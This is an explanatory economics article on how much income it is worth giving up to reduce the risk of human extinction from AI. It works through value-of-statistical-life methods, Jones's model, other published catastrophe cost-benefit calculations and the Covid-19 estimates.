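# How much income is it worth giving up to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI?

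## What does it mean to put a price on a lower risk of extinction?

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence think that advanced AI could one day kill everyone. Their estimates of the risk vary enormously, and nobody knows how much spending would reduce it. Economists can still ask how much income would be worth giving up for a given reduction in the risk. Governments answer a smaller version of this question whenever they decide whether a safety rule for cars or drinking water is worth its cost. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who works on growth, applied the same method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year makes sense in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. He wrote the paper before going on leave to work at the AI developer Anthropic,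 according to the newsletter Platypus Economics.

### The value of a statistical life

The method starts from what people pay to avoid small risks in ordinary life. A person's willingness to pay for a cut in risk is the most they could pay for it without ending up worse off. If someone would pay at most $100 for a slightly safer year, their willingness to pay is $100.

*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a Q&A page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example of how to value a lower risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. Economists call that total the value of a statistical life, or VSL.

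The name "value of a statistical life" (VSL) misleads people, and EPA has proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk reduction". The VSL is a rate, in dollars per unit of risk. Nobody in the example pays $10 million to rescue a particular person or agrees to die for that sum. The rate is also estimated from small risks. EPA's rules typically lower a person's chance of dying in a given year by at most 1 in 1,000. Jones's baseline, a one-off extinction risk of 1%, is ten times as large.

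Most of the evidence on the rate comes from wages, because employers have to pay more to fill deadlier jobs. Economists compare the pay in jobs with different death rates, allow as best they can for other differences between the jobs and the workers, and work out the extra pay per unit of extra risk. If a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death pays $1,000 more a year than an otherwise similar one, the implied VSL is $10 million. Most of the remaining evidence comes from surveys that ask people what they would pay for a small cut in risk. Economists can also infer the rate from what people spend on smoke detectors or optional car safety equipment.

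Estimates of the VSL vary widely. EPA's guidelines for economic analysis (2024) still base their central value on 26 estimates from 1974 to 1991, 21 from wage studies and five from surveys. In 2022 dollars they range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. Kniesner and Leeth produced both the lowest, for the United States, and one of $17.02 million, for Japan. EPA fits a curve to the estimates and uses its mean, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. The median estimate is lower, at about $8.6 million, because a few very high estimates pull the mean up. EPA acknowledges that the wage studies may contain considerable measurement error and that attitudes to risk may have changed since. The usual $10 million is a reasonable round number, but a VSL half or twice as large would also be well within the range of these estimates.

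Other departments use higher figures. The version of the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) in force since March 2026 gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the health department's central value as $14.1 million, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million. Both departments raise their figures each year for inflation and growth in real incomes, so these increases don't reflect new evidence about how people see risk.

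Agencies generally apply one value of a statistical life (VSL) to people of all ages. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission departed from that practice by setting the value for children at twice the adult figure, but it withdrew the guidance in a Federal Register notice (2026). According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), EPA stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone in January 2026, on the ground that its earlier practice conveyed false precision. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) describes this as a halt while EPA considers other techniques. EPA's page on the VSL, updated two weeks later, still recommends the default value.

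### A year of life in units of consumption

A price for small risks is not enough to analyse extinction. Large payments would make people noticeably poorer, and AI might make them much richer, so a model also needs some account of how good it is to be alive at different levels of income. Economists use flow utility for this: the wellbeing a person gets in one year from being alive and consuming. Jones writes it as

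u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ) / (1−θ)

where c is the year's consumption, in units that make today's level equal to 1. After death, flow utility is zero. The curvature θ sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At θ = 1 the second term becomes the natural logarithm of c, and utility keeps rising without limit. Above 1 it has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can break through. Jones uses θ = 2.

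The intercept ū matters here because people are comparing life with death. It would cancel out if they were only comparing levels of consumption. At θ = 2, the consumption term is −1/c, which is negative at any level of consumption, so without ū every year of life would count as worse than being dead.

Utility has no natural unit, and a further step turns it into something a reader can check against a bank statement:

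v = u(c) / (u′(c) c)

Here u′(c) is the utility from one more unit of consumption. The denominator is therefore the utility a year's consumption would provide if every dollar added only as much as the last one. So v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

If an American of about 40 has a VSL of $10 million, consumes $56,000 a year (Jones's figure for 2023) and has 40 years left to live (Kearsley's estimate is 40.7), their remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). The Department of Transportation's 2023 VSL of $13.2 million would make it 236. Spreading the 180 evenly over 40 years gives v = 180/40 = 4.5, or roughly $250,000 for each year of life.

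The value of a year, v, is a rate for small changes, just as the VSL is. If v is 4.5, someone with a 1% chance of losing the coming year would give up about 4.5% of that year's consumption to remove the risk. They can afford that, although nobody could give up 4.5 years of consumption out of a single year's income. A year is worth several times its consumption, valued at the last dollar, because the first few thousand dollars keep a person fed and housed, while the last few thousand buy much less important things. With c = 1 and θ = 2, v is ū − 1, so the intercept ū is 5.5 in this example. Doubling consumption would raise flow utility from 4.5 to 5.0. Under logarithmic utility, with the intercept reset to keep v at 4.5, doubling consumption would raise it to 5.2.

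Dividing a VSL evenly over the remaining years of life is a convention that EPA does not recommend. It assumes that the VSL is the sum of equal yearly values, and EPA notes that some empirical studies contradict such assumptions. Many wage studies find that the VSL rises towards middle age and then falls, while others find no clear pattern or an increase with age. The health department also divides the VSL into life-years, but it discounts later years first. The result depends on the discount rate, and any value for a year of life assumes one, even if it is unstated. At 3%, the 40.7 years shrink to 23.1, which gives $611,000 per life-year. At 7%, the figure is $1.03 million.

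### What extinction takes from the living

Jones treats extinction as a single event at a known date. People live through a first period, ten years long in his baseline. At the end of it everyone dies with probability δ, and otherwise life goes on. A person's expected lifetime utility is

u(c) + (1 − δ) β V

where V is the utility of the life still ahead at the danger date and β discounts it to the present, at about 1% a year. Spending on safety lowers δ and also lowers c. What extinction destroys, in this setup, is βV for each living person and nothing more. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the same choice on purpose. They argue that governments should do much more about catastrophic risks even if future generations do not matter at all.

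If we leave out future generations, the VSL applies directly, because a 1% chance that everyone dies gives each person a 1% chance of dying. Catastrophes with survivors need an adjustment. Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, out of a population of up to 9 billion, so they multiply the chance of such an event by 5/9 to get a lower bound on one person's risk.

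A VSL from the labour market may not fit this kind of death. A roofer accepts a risk that is familiar, partly under his control and likely to kill one person at a time. Extinction from AI would be new, catastrophic and, for nearly everyone, involuntary. EPA says all of these features affect how people perceive a risk, but it finds no consensus on how much voluntariness and control change what people would pay, or even on whether they raise or lower it. The direction of altruism's effect is clearer. EPA reports that people often pay more when a measure protects others as well as themselves, while the wage premium for a dangerous job mainly reflects the worker's own risk. Considering altruism alone, the VSL is probably too low for a threat to everyone.

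The timing of the danger matters too. Someone with 40 years left who dies ten years from now loses 30 of them. Jones scales the value of life down accordingly and then discounts it for the ten-year wait. In the running example the value of remaining life, K, is

K = 180 × 30/40 × 0.99^10 ≈ 122

years of current consumption, or about $6.8 million. If the danger were 20 years away, the same calculation would give about 74.

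This is a shortcut, since it weights all 40 years equally and then discounts only for the wait. Discounting every year from the start gives a K of about 128 at a 1% rate, 114 at 3%, and 85 at 7%. K is less sensitive to this choice than v is. Moving from equal weights to a 3% discount rate raises v, the value of a life-year, from 4.5 to about 7.8, but lowers K by less than a tenth. The higher value per year and the heavier discount on later years largely offset each other.

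### What a cut is worth and how much to spend

Multiplying a small cut in extinction risk by K gives its value in years of consumption. For the person in the example, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, is worth 0.001 × 122 = 0.122 years of consumption. That is about $6,800 as a single payment, or about $680 a year over the decade. These figures measure willingness to pay, which doesn't depend on whether anyone knows how to reduce the risk.

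People often confuse how much a lower risk is worth with how much to spend on reducing it. For example, according to Platypus Economics, airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and prevent about 5,000 deaths. At $10 million per death, people would be willing to pay up to $50 billion a year for that protection. That doesn't mean the country should spend $50 billion on airbags, because new cars already have them and a second set would not save another 5,000 people.

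Spending is optimal when the last dollar buys a reduction in risk that people value at one dollar. Suppose three projects could each reduce extinction risk, and each costs 1% of a year's consumption. The first would lower the risk by 0.08 percentage points, the second by 0.015 and the third by 0.005. In the running example, those cuts are worth 9.8%, 1.8% and 0.6% of a year's consumption. People would be willing to pay 12.2% for all three, but they should spend only 2%, on the first two, because the third costs more than it is worth. If none of the projects worked, people would still value a 0.1-point cut at 12.2%, but they should spend nothing on the projects.

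Safety research is not guaranteed to work. For small changes in risk, its value depends on the expected reduction. A project with a one in ten chance of lowering extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, and otherwise no effect, is worth about as much as a certain reduction of 0.01 percentage points, which is 1.2% of a year's consumption. So although the project will probably have no effect, it is worth funding if it costs 1% of a year's consumption, but not if it costs 2%.

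In Jones's approximate formula, the optimal share of income to spend on reducing the risk equals willingness to pay minus a term that shrinks as spending becomes more effective. A reader can therefore accept all his assumptions about the value of life and still reject the share of GDP he arrives at, because they doubt that money does much to make AI safer.

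## What do you get by multiplying the value of a life by the population?

To value a cut in risk for a whole country, regulators multiply the cut in each person's risk of death by the VSL and by the number of people who benefit. For extinction, the result is the linear figure, which doubles when the cut in risk doubles, however large the figure already is. With a VSL of $10 million and 340 million Americans, a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of extinction is valued at $10,000 a person, or $3.4 trillion for the country.

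### Asteroids and colliders

Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, did calculations of this kind in his book *Catastrophe* (2004), including one for an asteroid strike that kills 1.5 billion people. According to Insurance Journal's (2017) account, the loss would be $3 quadrillion (3,000 trillion), or $2 million per death. If the chance of such a strike is 1 in 250,000 a year, the expected loss is $12 billion a year, compared with actual spending on asteroid defence of about $50 million.

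In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Jason Matheny concluded that ordinary VSLs would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity had only a generation left, according to RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020). The astronomer Martin Rees gave a newspaper a rougher estimate of $1 billion a year. Boslough (2019) reconstructs the assumptions behind it: an impact every few million years that kills a billion people, a value of several million dollars for each life, and a recovery that costs a decade of world GDP. Posner's assumed impact is roughly ten times as frequent as Rees's, which accounts for most of the gap between their estimates.

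*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes how Posner also weighed the costs and benefits of a particle collider on Long Island that some people feared might create a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. Posner valued each life at only $50,000, multiplied by six billion people, and doubled the result as a crude allowance for future lives. That gave $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting. He assumed a 1-in-10-million chance of disaster in each of ten years, so the expected loss was $500 million. The collider's benefits were worth $2.1 billion and its costs were $1.7 billion, so after subtracting the expected loss, society was $100 million worse off.

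Posner admitted that his figure of $250 million for the yearly benefit was arbitrary. Johnson, a law professor, arbitrarily chose $350 million instead, lowered the value of a life to $35,000, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future lives, but including it still gives a gain of about $950 million. The conclusion about the collider therefore depends on guesses that nobody can check.

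### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a ten-year programme of US government spending against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant.

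They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion. The items they list add up to about $320 billion. At most $10 billion of that is for AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest is for protection against pandemics. So the calculation mostly supports spending on biosecurity, even though it often comes up in debates about AI.

In return, they expect the programme to cut the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total risk. To defend this estimate, they ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

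After the 5/9 adjustment for survivors, a 0.1-point cut in the risk lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets all the benefits at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefits to $646 billion, still well above $400 billion.

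They also try other assumptions:

| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1-point cut, $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| 0.1-point cut, $100,000 per year of healthy life, 7% | $412 billion | 1.0 |
| 0.5-point cut, $7 million per life, 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5-point cut, $11.8 million per life, 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

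The second row leaves out people who will be born before the catastrophe would have happened. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025. The programme therefore passes even if we give no weight to people who don't exist yet.

In the third row, Shulman and Thornley use a standard from health economics, where analysts often ask whether a treatment costs less than some threshold per year of healthy life. The programme just passes at $100,000 a year. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers still cite, it would be worth about $206 billion, half its cost. Shulman and Thornley say the $50,000 figure has no particular justification and nobody has updated it since the mid-1990s. They also think many of the projects would pass even at that threshold.

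The ratio of 20 in the last row depends mainly on the size of the risk cut. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate than 0.1, and using it multiplies the benefit by five. But this estimate is their own judgement, and it requires the programme to remove more than a quarter of the total risk. The higher VSL and the lower discount rate together multiply the benefit by about 2.5, and they are easier to defend because both are ordinary government practice.

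All of these figures leave out people in other countries. On the cautious assumptions, a project that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would not be worth it for the United States alone, but it could be well worth it for a group of countries that shared the cost.

A benefit of $646 billion is just under $2,000 per American, and the programme would cost about $1,200 each, spread over a decade. Someone who consumes $56,000 a year could pay that without much hardship, so applying a VSL from the labour market requires only modest extrapolation.

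### A bill nobody could pay

Jones does the same multiplication with a much larger risk, a 1% chance of death. At a VSL of $10 million, removing that risk is worth $100,000 a person, while GDP per person is about $85,000. He doesn't regard this as absurd, because the payment protects all the years a person has left and GDP per person is only one year's output. Spread over 10 to 20 years, $100,000 is about 6% to 12% of GDP per person each year.

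Spreading the payments over time can't always make the linear figure affordable. If extinction were certain and money could prevent it, the figure for the United States would be $10 million times 340 million people, or $3.4 quadrillion, which is about 118 years of American GDP. The person in the running example has 40 years left, and GDP per person over those years would total $3.4 million at today's level. The linear figure is $10 million per person, almost three times that total, and people would still need some of their income to live on.

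Johnson multiplies $5 million per life by six billion people and gets $30 quadrillion, about 300 years of world output at $100 trillion a year. Counting future people makes the total far larger. RealClearScience reports a calculation that values every present and future life at $50,000 and puts the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion, which implies three quadrillion lives. That would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times what the world economy produces. Johnson goes further and assumes that the population stays at six billion until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable in five billion years. At $129,000 per person per year, the total is $3.87 trillion trillion.

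Johnson goes too far in taking results like these as evidence that cost-benefit analysis has little to offer when the world is at stake. The septillions come from counting everyone who might ever live, which an analyst can choose not to do. The $3.4 quadrillion for living Americans comes from assuming that people would keep paying the same amount for each reduction in risk, however much they had already paid. A person who pays $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk still has nearly all their income, so the next $100 hurts about as little as the first. After several hundred such payments, they would have to give up food and rent to pay more.

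In the running example, the linear figure equals a full year's consumption when the risk cut is 0.56 percentage points. For a cut of 0.01 points, it is $1,000, which is under 2% of a year's consumption, so the error is small. The exact correction depends on how quickly money becomes more valuable as people give it up, but any correction must be large at Jones's 1% and very small in Shulman and Thornley's most cautious case.

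### Does the price per unit of risk stay the same?

Limited income is one reason to doubt that a price per life estimated from risks of about 1 in 10,000 applies to every other risk. Posner had another reason, which was that he thought willingness to pay falls faster than risk when the risk is very small. Wage studies available to him suggested about $5 million per life, so he used a hundredth of that for the collider. He reasoned that some people would not accept a one-in-two chance of death for any amount of money, so perhaps they would accept a minute chance without asking for any.

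Johnson objects that a life is worth no less when the chance of losing it is small, and that a discount for small risks builds people's confused thinking about risk into the calculation.

Johnson is right to reject Posner's discount, but a better reason to reject it is that small risks add up. A government that ignored a thousand separate 1-in-10-million risks would be ignoring a combined risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is the sort of risk that wage studies price. The discount isn't irrational just because it changes the VSL as the stakes grow, since the VSL is a rate.

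Posner's other example, the one-in-two chance of death, concerns how much people would have to be paid to accept a risk. That sum has no upper limit, whereas nobody can pay more to avoid a risk than they have. For small risks the two sums should be close. As the risk grows, people demand more per unit of risk to accept it but will pay less per unit to avoid it. Jones asks what people would pay, which treats the danger from AI as something they already face. If they had a right not to face it, the relevant sum would be what AI developers would have to pay them, which could be much higher at a 1% risk.

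Boslough makes the more basic objection that people place wildly different values on irreplaceable things, including human lives, so nobody can measure those values objectively. Economists can reply that a VSL is an average of what people actually give up, so it doesn't require them to agree. That reply works better for jobs than for extinction. A worker who dislikes the bargain can look for a safer job, but everyone gets the same protection from extinction whether or not they think it is worth their share of the cost.

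### A risk that everyone shares

The linear method would value two threats to 340 million Americans equally if the first were certain to kill exactly 1% of them, without anyone knowing who, and the second had a 1% chance of killing them all and a 99% chance of killing nobody. Each person's risk is 1% in both cases, and the expected number of deaths is 3.4 million. Many people would think the second threat is worse, which economists call catastrophe aversion. A wage study can't detect this preference, because accidents at work seldom kill many people at once.

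In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) raises this problem while discussing Jones's paper. She points out that Jones has to assume that losing all human life costs the same as the sum of the individual losses. She notes that the assumption has a precedent, but doubts that it matches what societies have shown they will pay.

For a purely selfish person, the assumption is correct. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model two yearly risks, dying alone and dying with everyone else. A selfish person adds the two together, since either kind of death ends their life. People who also care about their descendants treat the two risks differently, because if births replace deaths, a family outlives any one of its members and only extinction can end it.

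Suppose a person's yearly risk of dying from causes other than extinction is 2%, the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, and consumption never changes. If the extinction risk doubles to 0.2%, the expected value of the future falls by about 5% for a selfish person and by half for someone who values the whole family line equally. The extra loss comes from caring about people who are not yet born, so it can't be added to a calculation that is supposed to exclude them. Growiec and Prettner also find that people who expect extinction are less willing to invest in preventing it, because they have less reason to wait for future benefits.

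There are also reasons to value preventing extinction at less than the summed value of individual lives. Extinction would leave nobody to grieve, whereas an ordinary death leaves grieving relatives. Johnson adds that American tort law generally compensates for the suffering before a death and for the family's losses, but not for the death itself. This tells us little about what living people would pay to stay alive, but it does show that the summed value isn't a natural minimum.

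How people die could also matter. Shulman and Thornley note that the EPA and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents, because cancer is usually a more unpleasant way to die. Shulman and Thornley suggest also using a higher VSL for deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. How far this applies to AI depends on how an AI catastrophe would kill people.

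### Did evolution make people fear shared risks more?

The economist Arthur Robson gave an evolutionary reason why people might be more averse to shared risks, which Robson and Samuelson (2019) explain in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*. In a simple example, creatures each have either one or three offspring, with equal probability, and then die. If their luck is independent, a large population averages two offspring each, so after ten generations it is 1,024 times as large. If they all share the same luck, a typical run of ten generations has five that triple the population and five that leave it unchanged, so it grows only 243-fold. Shared risks reduce typical growth because good and bad luck no longer cancel out within each generation, and the effects compound over time. Natural selection should therefore favour creatures that avoid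 shared risks.

Evolution may affect patience in a similar way. In *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009), shared uncertainty about survival leads evolution to favour people who discount the future more than individual mortality and population growth alone would imply.

The argument is less secure than it looks. Robatto and Szentes showed that in a population that grows continuously and has no age structure, evolution favours neither shared nor individual risks to the growth rate over the other. Robson and Samuelson accept this result and explain that the two models compare the same gamble with different safe alternatives. When they add ages to the continuous model, the two kinds of risk differ again, but not always in the same direction. Shared risks to fertility speed up population growth if they fall on the young and slow it down if they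 fall on the old. Shared risks to mortality speed it up at all ages. Since extinction is a risk to mortality, this version doesn't support a higher VSL. However, *The evolution of risk attitudes with fertility thresholds* (Robson and Samuelson, 2022) finds that evolution can favour extremely strong aversion to shared risks if people need a minimum level of consumption to have children.

Extending any of this to extinction also has a simpler problem. Natural selection favours caution because cautious families leave more descendants than reckless ones, which can't happen if an event kills everyone. Evolution could have made people afraid of famines and plagues that wiped out neighbouring groups, and that fear might carry over to AI, but it can't have adapted them to the risk of losing the whole species.

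### What polls and budgets reveal

It would be better to ask people directly. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it at all. Support was strong, but respondents didn't have to choose between a sum of money and a stated cut in the risk, so their answers don't show how much they would pay.

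Chevalier instead tries to infer a value per life from US spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that without any defence, the yearly chance of an asteroid strike fatal to the United States or a substantial part of it is about 2.4 in a million. She guesses that NASA's work has halved this chance, which removes a risk of about 12 in a million over ten years. Across 340 million people, that saves about 4,100 lives in expectation. If the work cost $3 billion, which is a generous estimate, the country paid about $0.75 million per life. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would give for a danger ten years away.

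The estimate is rough. About two-fifths of the risk comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, and Chevalier counts a hit from one of them as killing every American. Leaving out these smaller asteroids raises the price to about $1.2 million per life. But she counts only ten years of protection, so the price is lower if the benefit lasts longer. The estimate would have to be far too low for the true price to reach the usual VSL.

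Chevalier offers two explanations for the low spending. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths. Or they may care a great deal but find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely event. If the second explanation is right, spending on AI risk should be even harder to judge, because astronomers can at least track asteroids and estimate their paths, while the probability of an AI catastrophe is largely a matter of opinion.

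Governments also have a reason to spend less than their citizens would want the world to spend, because a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Chevalier estimates that the European Union spends about half as much per person on asteroid defense as the United States, and that other countries spend almost nothing. She expects the problem to be worse for AI, where a country that holds back for safety also gives up profits that its rivals can take.

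## Why can people not pay what the linear figure says?

In the running example, the linear method values removing a 1% risk of extinction at 122% of a year's consumption. For someone who consumes $56,000 a year, that is about $68,000, which they couldn't pay if it were all due within a year. The most they would pay is less than that, and the flow utility function is enough to calculate it.

### The exact amount

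Suppose a person gives up a share w of one year's consumption, and in return the extinction risk falls by δ. The payment lowers this year's utility from u(1) to u(1 − w). The gain is δ times the utility of the life still ahead at the danger date, discounted to today. At today's level of consumption, marginal utility is 1, so a life worth K years of consumption is also worth K units of utility. The most the person would pay is the w that makes the loss equal to the gain:

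u(1) − u(1 − w) = δK

The intercept cancels on the left because the person is alive this year whether or not they pay. It affects the answer only through K. With θ = 1, the left side is −ln(1 − w), which gives

w = 1 − exp(−δK)

With θ = 2, the left side is w/(1 − w), and

w = δK / (1 + δK)

With K = 122, the amounts as a share of one year's consumption are:

| Cut in risk | Linear figure | Exact, θ = 1 | Exact, θ = 2 | Exact in dollars, θ = 2 |
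|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | $675 |
| 0.1 points | 12% | 11.5% | 10.9% | $6,100 |
| 1 point | 122% | 70.5% | 55% | $30,800 |
| 10 points | 1,220% | almost 100% | 92% | $51,800 |

The linear figure is too high because each extra dollar a person pays reduces their utility more than the one before. If they pay in slices of $5,600, a tenth of the year's consumption, then at θ = 2 the first slice reduces utility as much as losing 11% of a year's consumption would if every dollar were valued like the last one today. For the sixth slice the figure is 50%, and for the ninth it is 500%. No gain could make up for the tenth. A person who has paid $30,800 values the next dollar almost five times as much as they did at the start, so they stop there, although the linear figure is more than twice as high.

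At θ = 2, the linear figure is too high by exactly the proportion δK, which is 12% for a 0.1-point cut in risk and 122% for a 1-point cut. At θ = 1, the error is about half as large when δK is small. The linear figure is therefore a good guide only when δK is well below 1. At θ = 2, the error is under 10% only for cuts smaller than about 0.08 points.

The bottom row of the table shouldn't be taken literally, because nobody could pay such sums in one year. With logarithmic utility, a person who bought a 10-point cut in risk would have 28 cents left to live on for the year. At θ = 2 they would have about $4,200, and their flow utility would be well below zero, so they would be living through a year worse than death to reach better ones. If the danger were ten years away, people wouldn't have to pay the whole sum in a single year.

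### More time to pay

Someone who pays the same share of consumption in each of ten years needs to lose only a tenth as much utility in each year, so δK/10 replaces δK in the formulas. At θ = 2, the yearly shares are 1.2% for a cut of 0.1 points, 10.9% for 1 point and 55% for 10 points. The person pays more in total this way. For the 1-point cut they would hand over about $61,000 during the decade, twice what they would give up in a single year and not far below the linear $68,000. (These figures ignore discounting within the decade. At 1% a year, it would raise the 10.9% to 11.3%.)

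At Jones's baseline risk of 1%, the exact formula cuts the amount worth paying by more than half if it is paid in a single year, but by only about a tenth if it is spread over ten years, from 12.2% of consumption a year to 10.9%. The objection that nobody could afford the linear figure is therefore weak when the risk is 1% and people have a decade to pay. It is strong when the risk is 10%, because the linear figure is then 122% of consumption a year even when spread over ten years.

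The yearly sacrifice is much larger when there is less warning. If the danger were two years away, the person would have more life to lose, and K would be about 168. Removing a 1% risk would be worth 46% of consumption in each of the two years. With 20 years of warning, K is about 74, and removing the same risk is worth 3.5% of consumption each year.

The longest possible schedule is a whole lifetime. Suppose the risk is immediate and the person can pay for its removal with a fixed share of consumption in each of their remaining 40 years. Discounting drops out, because the payments and the years at stake are the same years, and the condition is

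u(1) − u(1 − w) = δv

With v = 4.5 and θ = 2, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 4.3% of consumption for life. That is about $96,000 over 40 years, close to the $100,000 that a VSL of $10 million implies. Removing certain death is worth 82% of consumption, or $1.8 million over the same period. So a person with a VSL of $10 million would pay less than a fifth of that $10 million to save their own life. They would keep about $10,200 a year because, in this example, living on that amount is no better than being dead.

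Data on actual spending provide some evidence of the same gap. *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic, and at Gunpoint* (Hugonnier and colleagues, 2018) defines a "gunpoint" value of life, the most a person would pay to avoid certain and instant death. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) reports that the 2018 paper used the health and insurance spending of about 8,000 people to estimate this value at $447,000, against a VSL of $8.4 million. The ratio is 19 to 1, compared with 5.5 to 1 in the running example.

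When people pay over a lifetime, those at higher risk of dying would pay more for the same reduction in risk. Someone with a 50% chance of dying now would pay 8.1% of consumption for life to lower it to 49%, nearly twice the 4.3% that someone else would pay to go from 1% to zero. The first person has a roughly even chance of dying before making the payments, so money matters less to them. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. It doesn't arise in Jones's model, where people pay before the danger date, while they are certainly alive.

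### How fast does the pain grow?

All of these corrections depend on θ, and the evidence on θ conflicts. Research on financial markets and the wider economy usually puts it between 2 and 5, but the way the VSL varies with income implies a much lower value. With the utility function used here, a 1% rise in consumption raises the VSL by θ + 1/v percent, which is 2.2% at θ = 2. Martin and Pindyck report that studies of the VSL and income find a rise of only 0.5% to 0.6%. To match that, θ would have to be about a third.

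With so little curvature, the person would give up 92% of a year's consumption to remove a 1% risk, and all of it to remove any risk above about 1.2%. It is hard to believe that anyone would do this. Either the income studies understate how fast the VSL rises, or a single utility function can't describe both how people value their lives and how they feel about losing most of their income.

The conflict hardly matters when people have ten years to pay, because curvature makes a large difference only when they have to cut their consumption a lot. For a 1-point cut in risk, the yearly share is 11.9% at θ = 1/3, 11.5% at θ = 1 and 10.9% at θ = 2.

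### The price of accepting a risk

The same reasoning runs in reverse if somebody offers the person money to put up with an additional risk. They need an extra share a of consumption that satisfies

u(1 + a) − u(1) = δK

When people are paid to accept the risk, each extra dollar does less good than the one before, so the payment must be larger than the linear figure. At θ = 1 it is exp(δK) − 1 as a share of a year's consumption. If it is made in a single year, that is 239%, or $134,000, for a 1% risk and about $11 billion for a 10% risk. At θ = 2 the payment is δK/(1 − δK), which grows without limit as δK approaches 1. Even unlimited consumption for a year would raise that year's flow utility only from 4.5 to 5.5. In the running example, a risk above 0.82% lowers expected utility by more than that, so no payment in a single year could compensate for it.

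Over ten years at θ = 2, the yearly shares of consumption are:

| Change in risk | Most they would pay to avoid it | Linear figure | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 point | 10.9% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| 10 points | 55% | 122% | no sum is enough |

If AI developers had to compensate everyone for a 1% risk, they would owe this person about $7,800 a year for ten years. The person would pay about $6,100 a year to eliminate the same risk. Which amount applies depends on whether the person has a right to be free of the risk or the developers have a right to impose it, a difference of $1,700 a year. At a 10% risk, who holds the right matters even more, because no payment would persuade the person to consent.

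These calculations also answer Posner's argument for discounting tiny risks, because they show that a person can refuse every offer to take a high risk and still charge the ordinary price for a low one. Someone with θ = 2 would not accept an immediate risk of death above 18% for any income, but would accept a one-in-a-million risk for about $10, as their VSL implies.

### What economists calculated for Covid-19

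The pandemic gave economists a reason to apply this correction to a real threat. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, notes that at a VSL of about $10 million, preventing 100,000 deaths is worth $1 trillion. His first reason this might be too much is that the VSL applies to small changes in risk, and the pandemic threatened large ones.

In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) estimated how much too high the linear figure might be. They imagined cutting everyone's consumption by the same percentage for one year to avoid all the deaths the virus would have caused that year. They then calculated the largest cut that would leave total utility, added up over people of all ages, no lower than if the pandemic had run its course.

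Their linear answer is the death rate times v times the years each victim loses. They set v at 6 by spreading the EPA's value of $7.4 million over 40 years and dividing by yearly consumption of $31,000, both for 2006. They estimated that the average victim would lose 14.5 years. They took a death rate of 0.81% of the population from Imperial College London's projections, which assumed that three-quarters of people would catch the virus. They also tried 0.44%, after antibody tests in Indiana suggested that the virus killed a smaller share of the people it infected.

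| Death rate | Linear | Exact, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81% | 70.5% | 41.3% |
| 0.44% | 38.4% | 27.7% |

The exact column uses the same formula as before, with the linear answer in place of δK. The 41.3% becomes 37% if v is 5 and 45% if v is 7.

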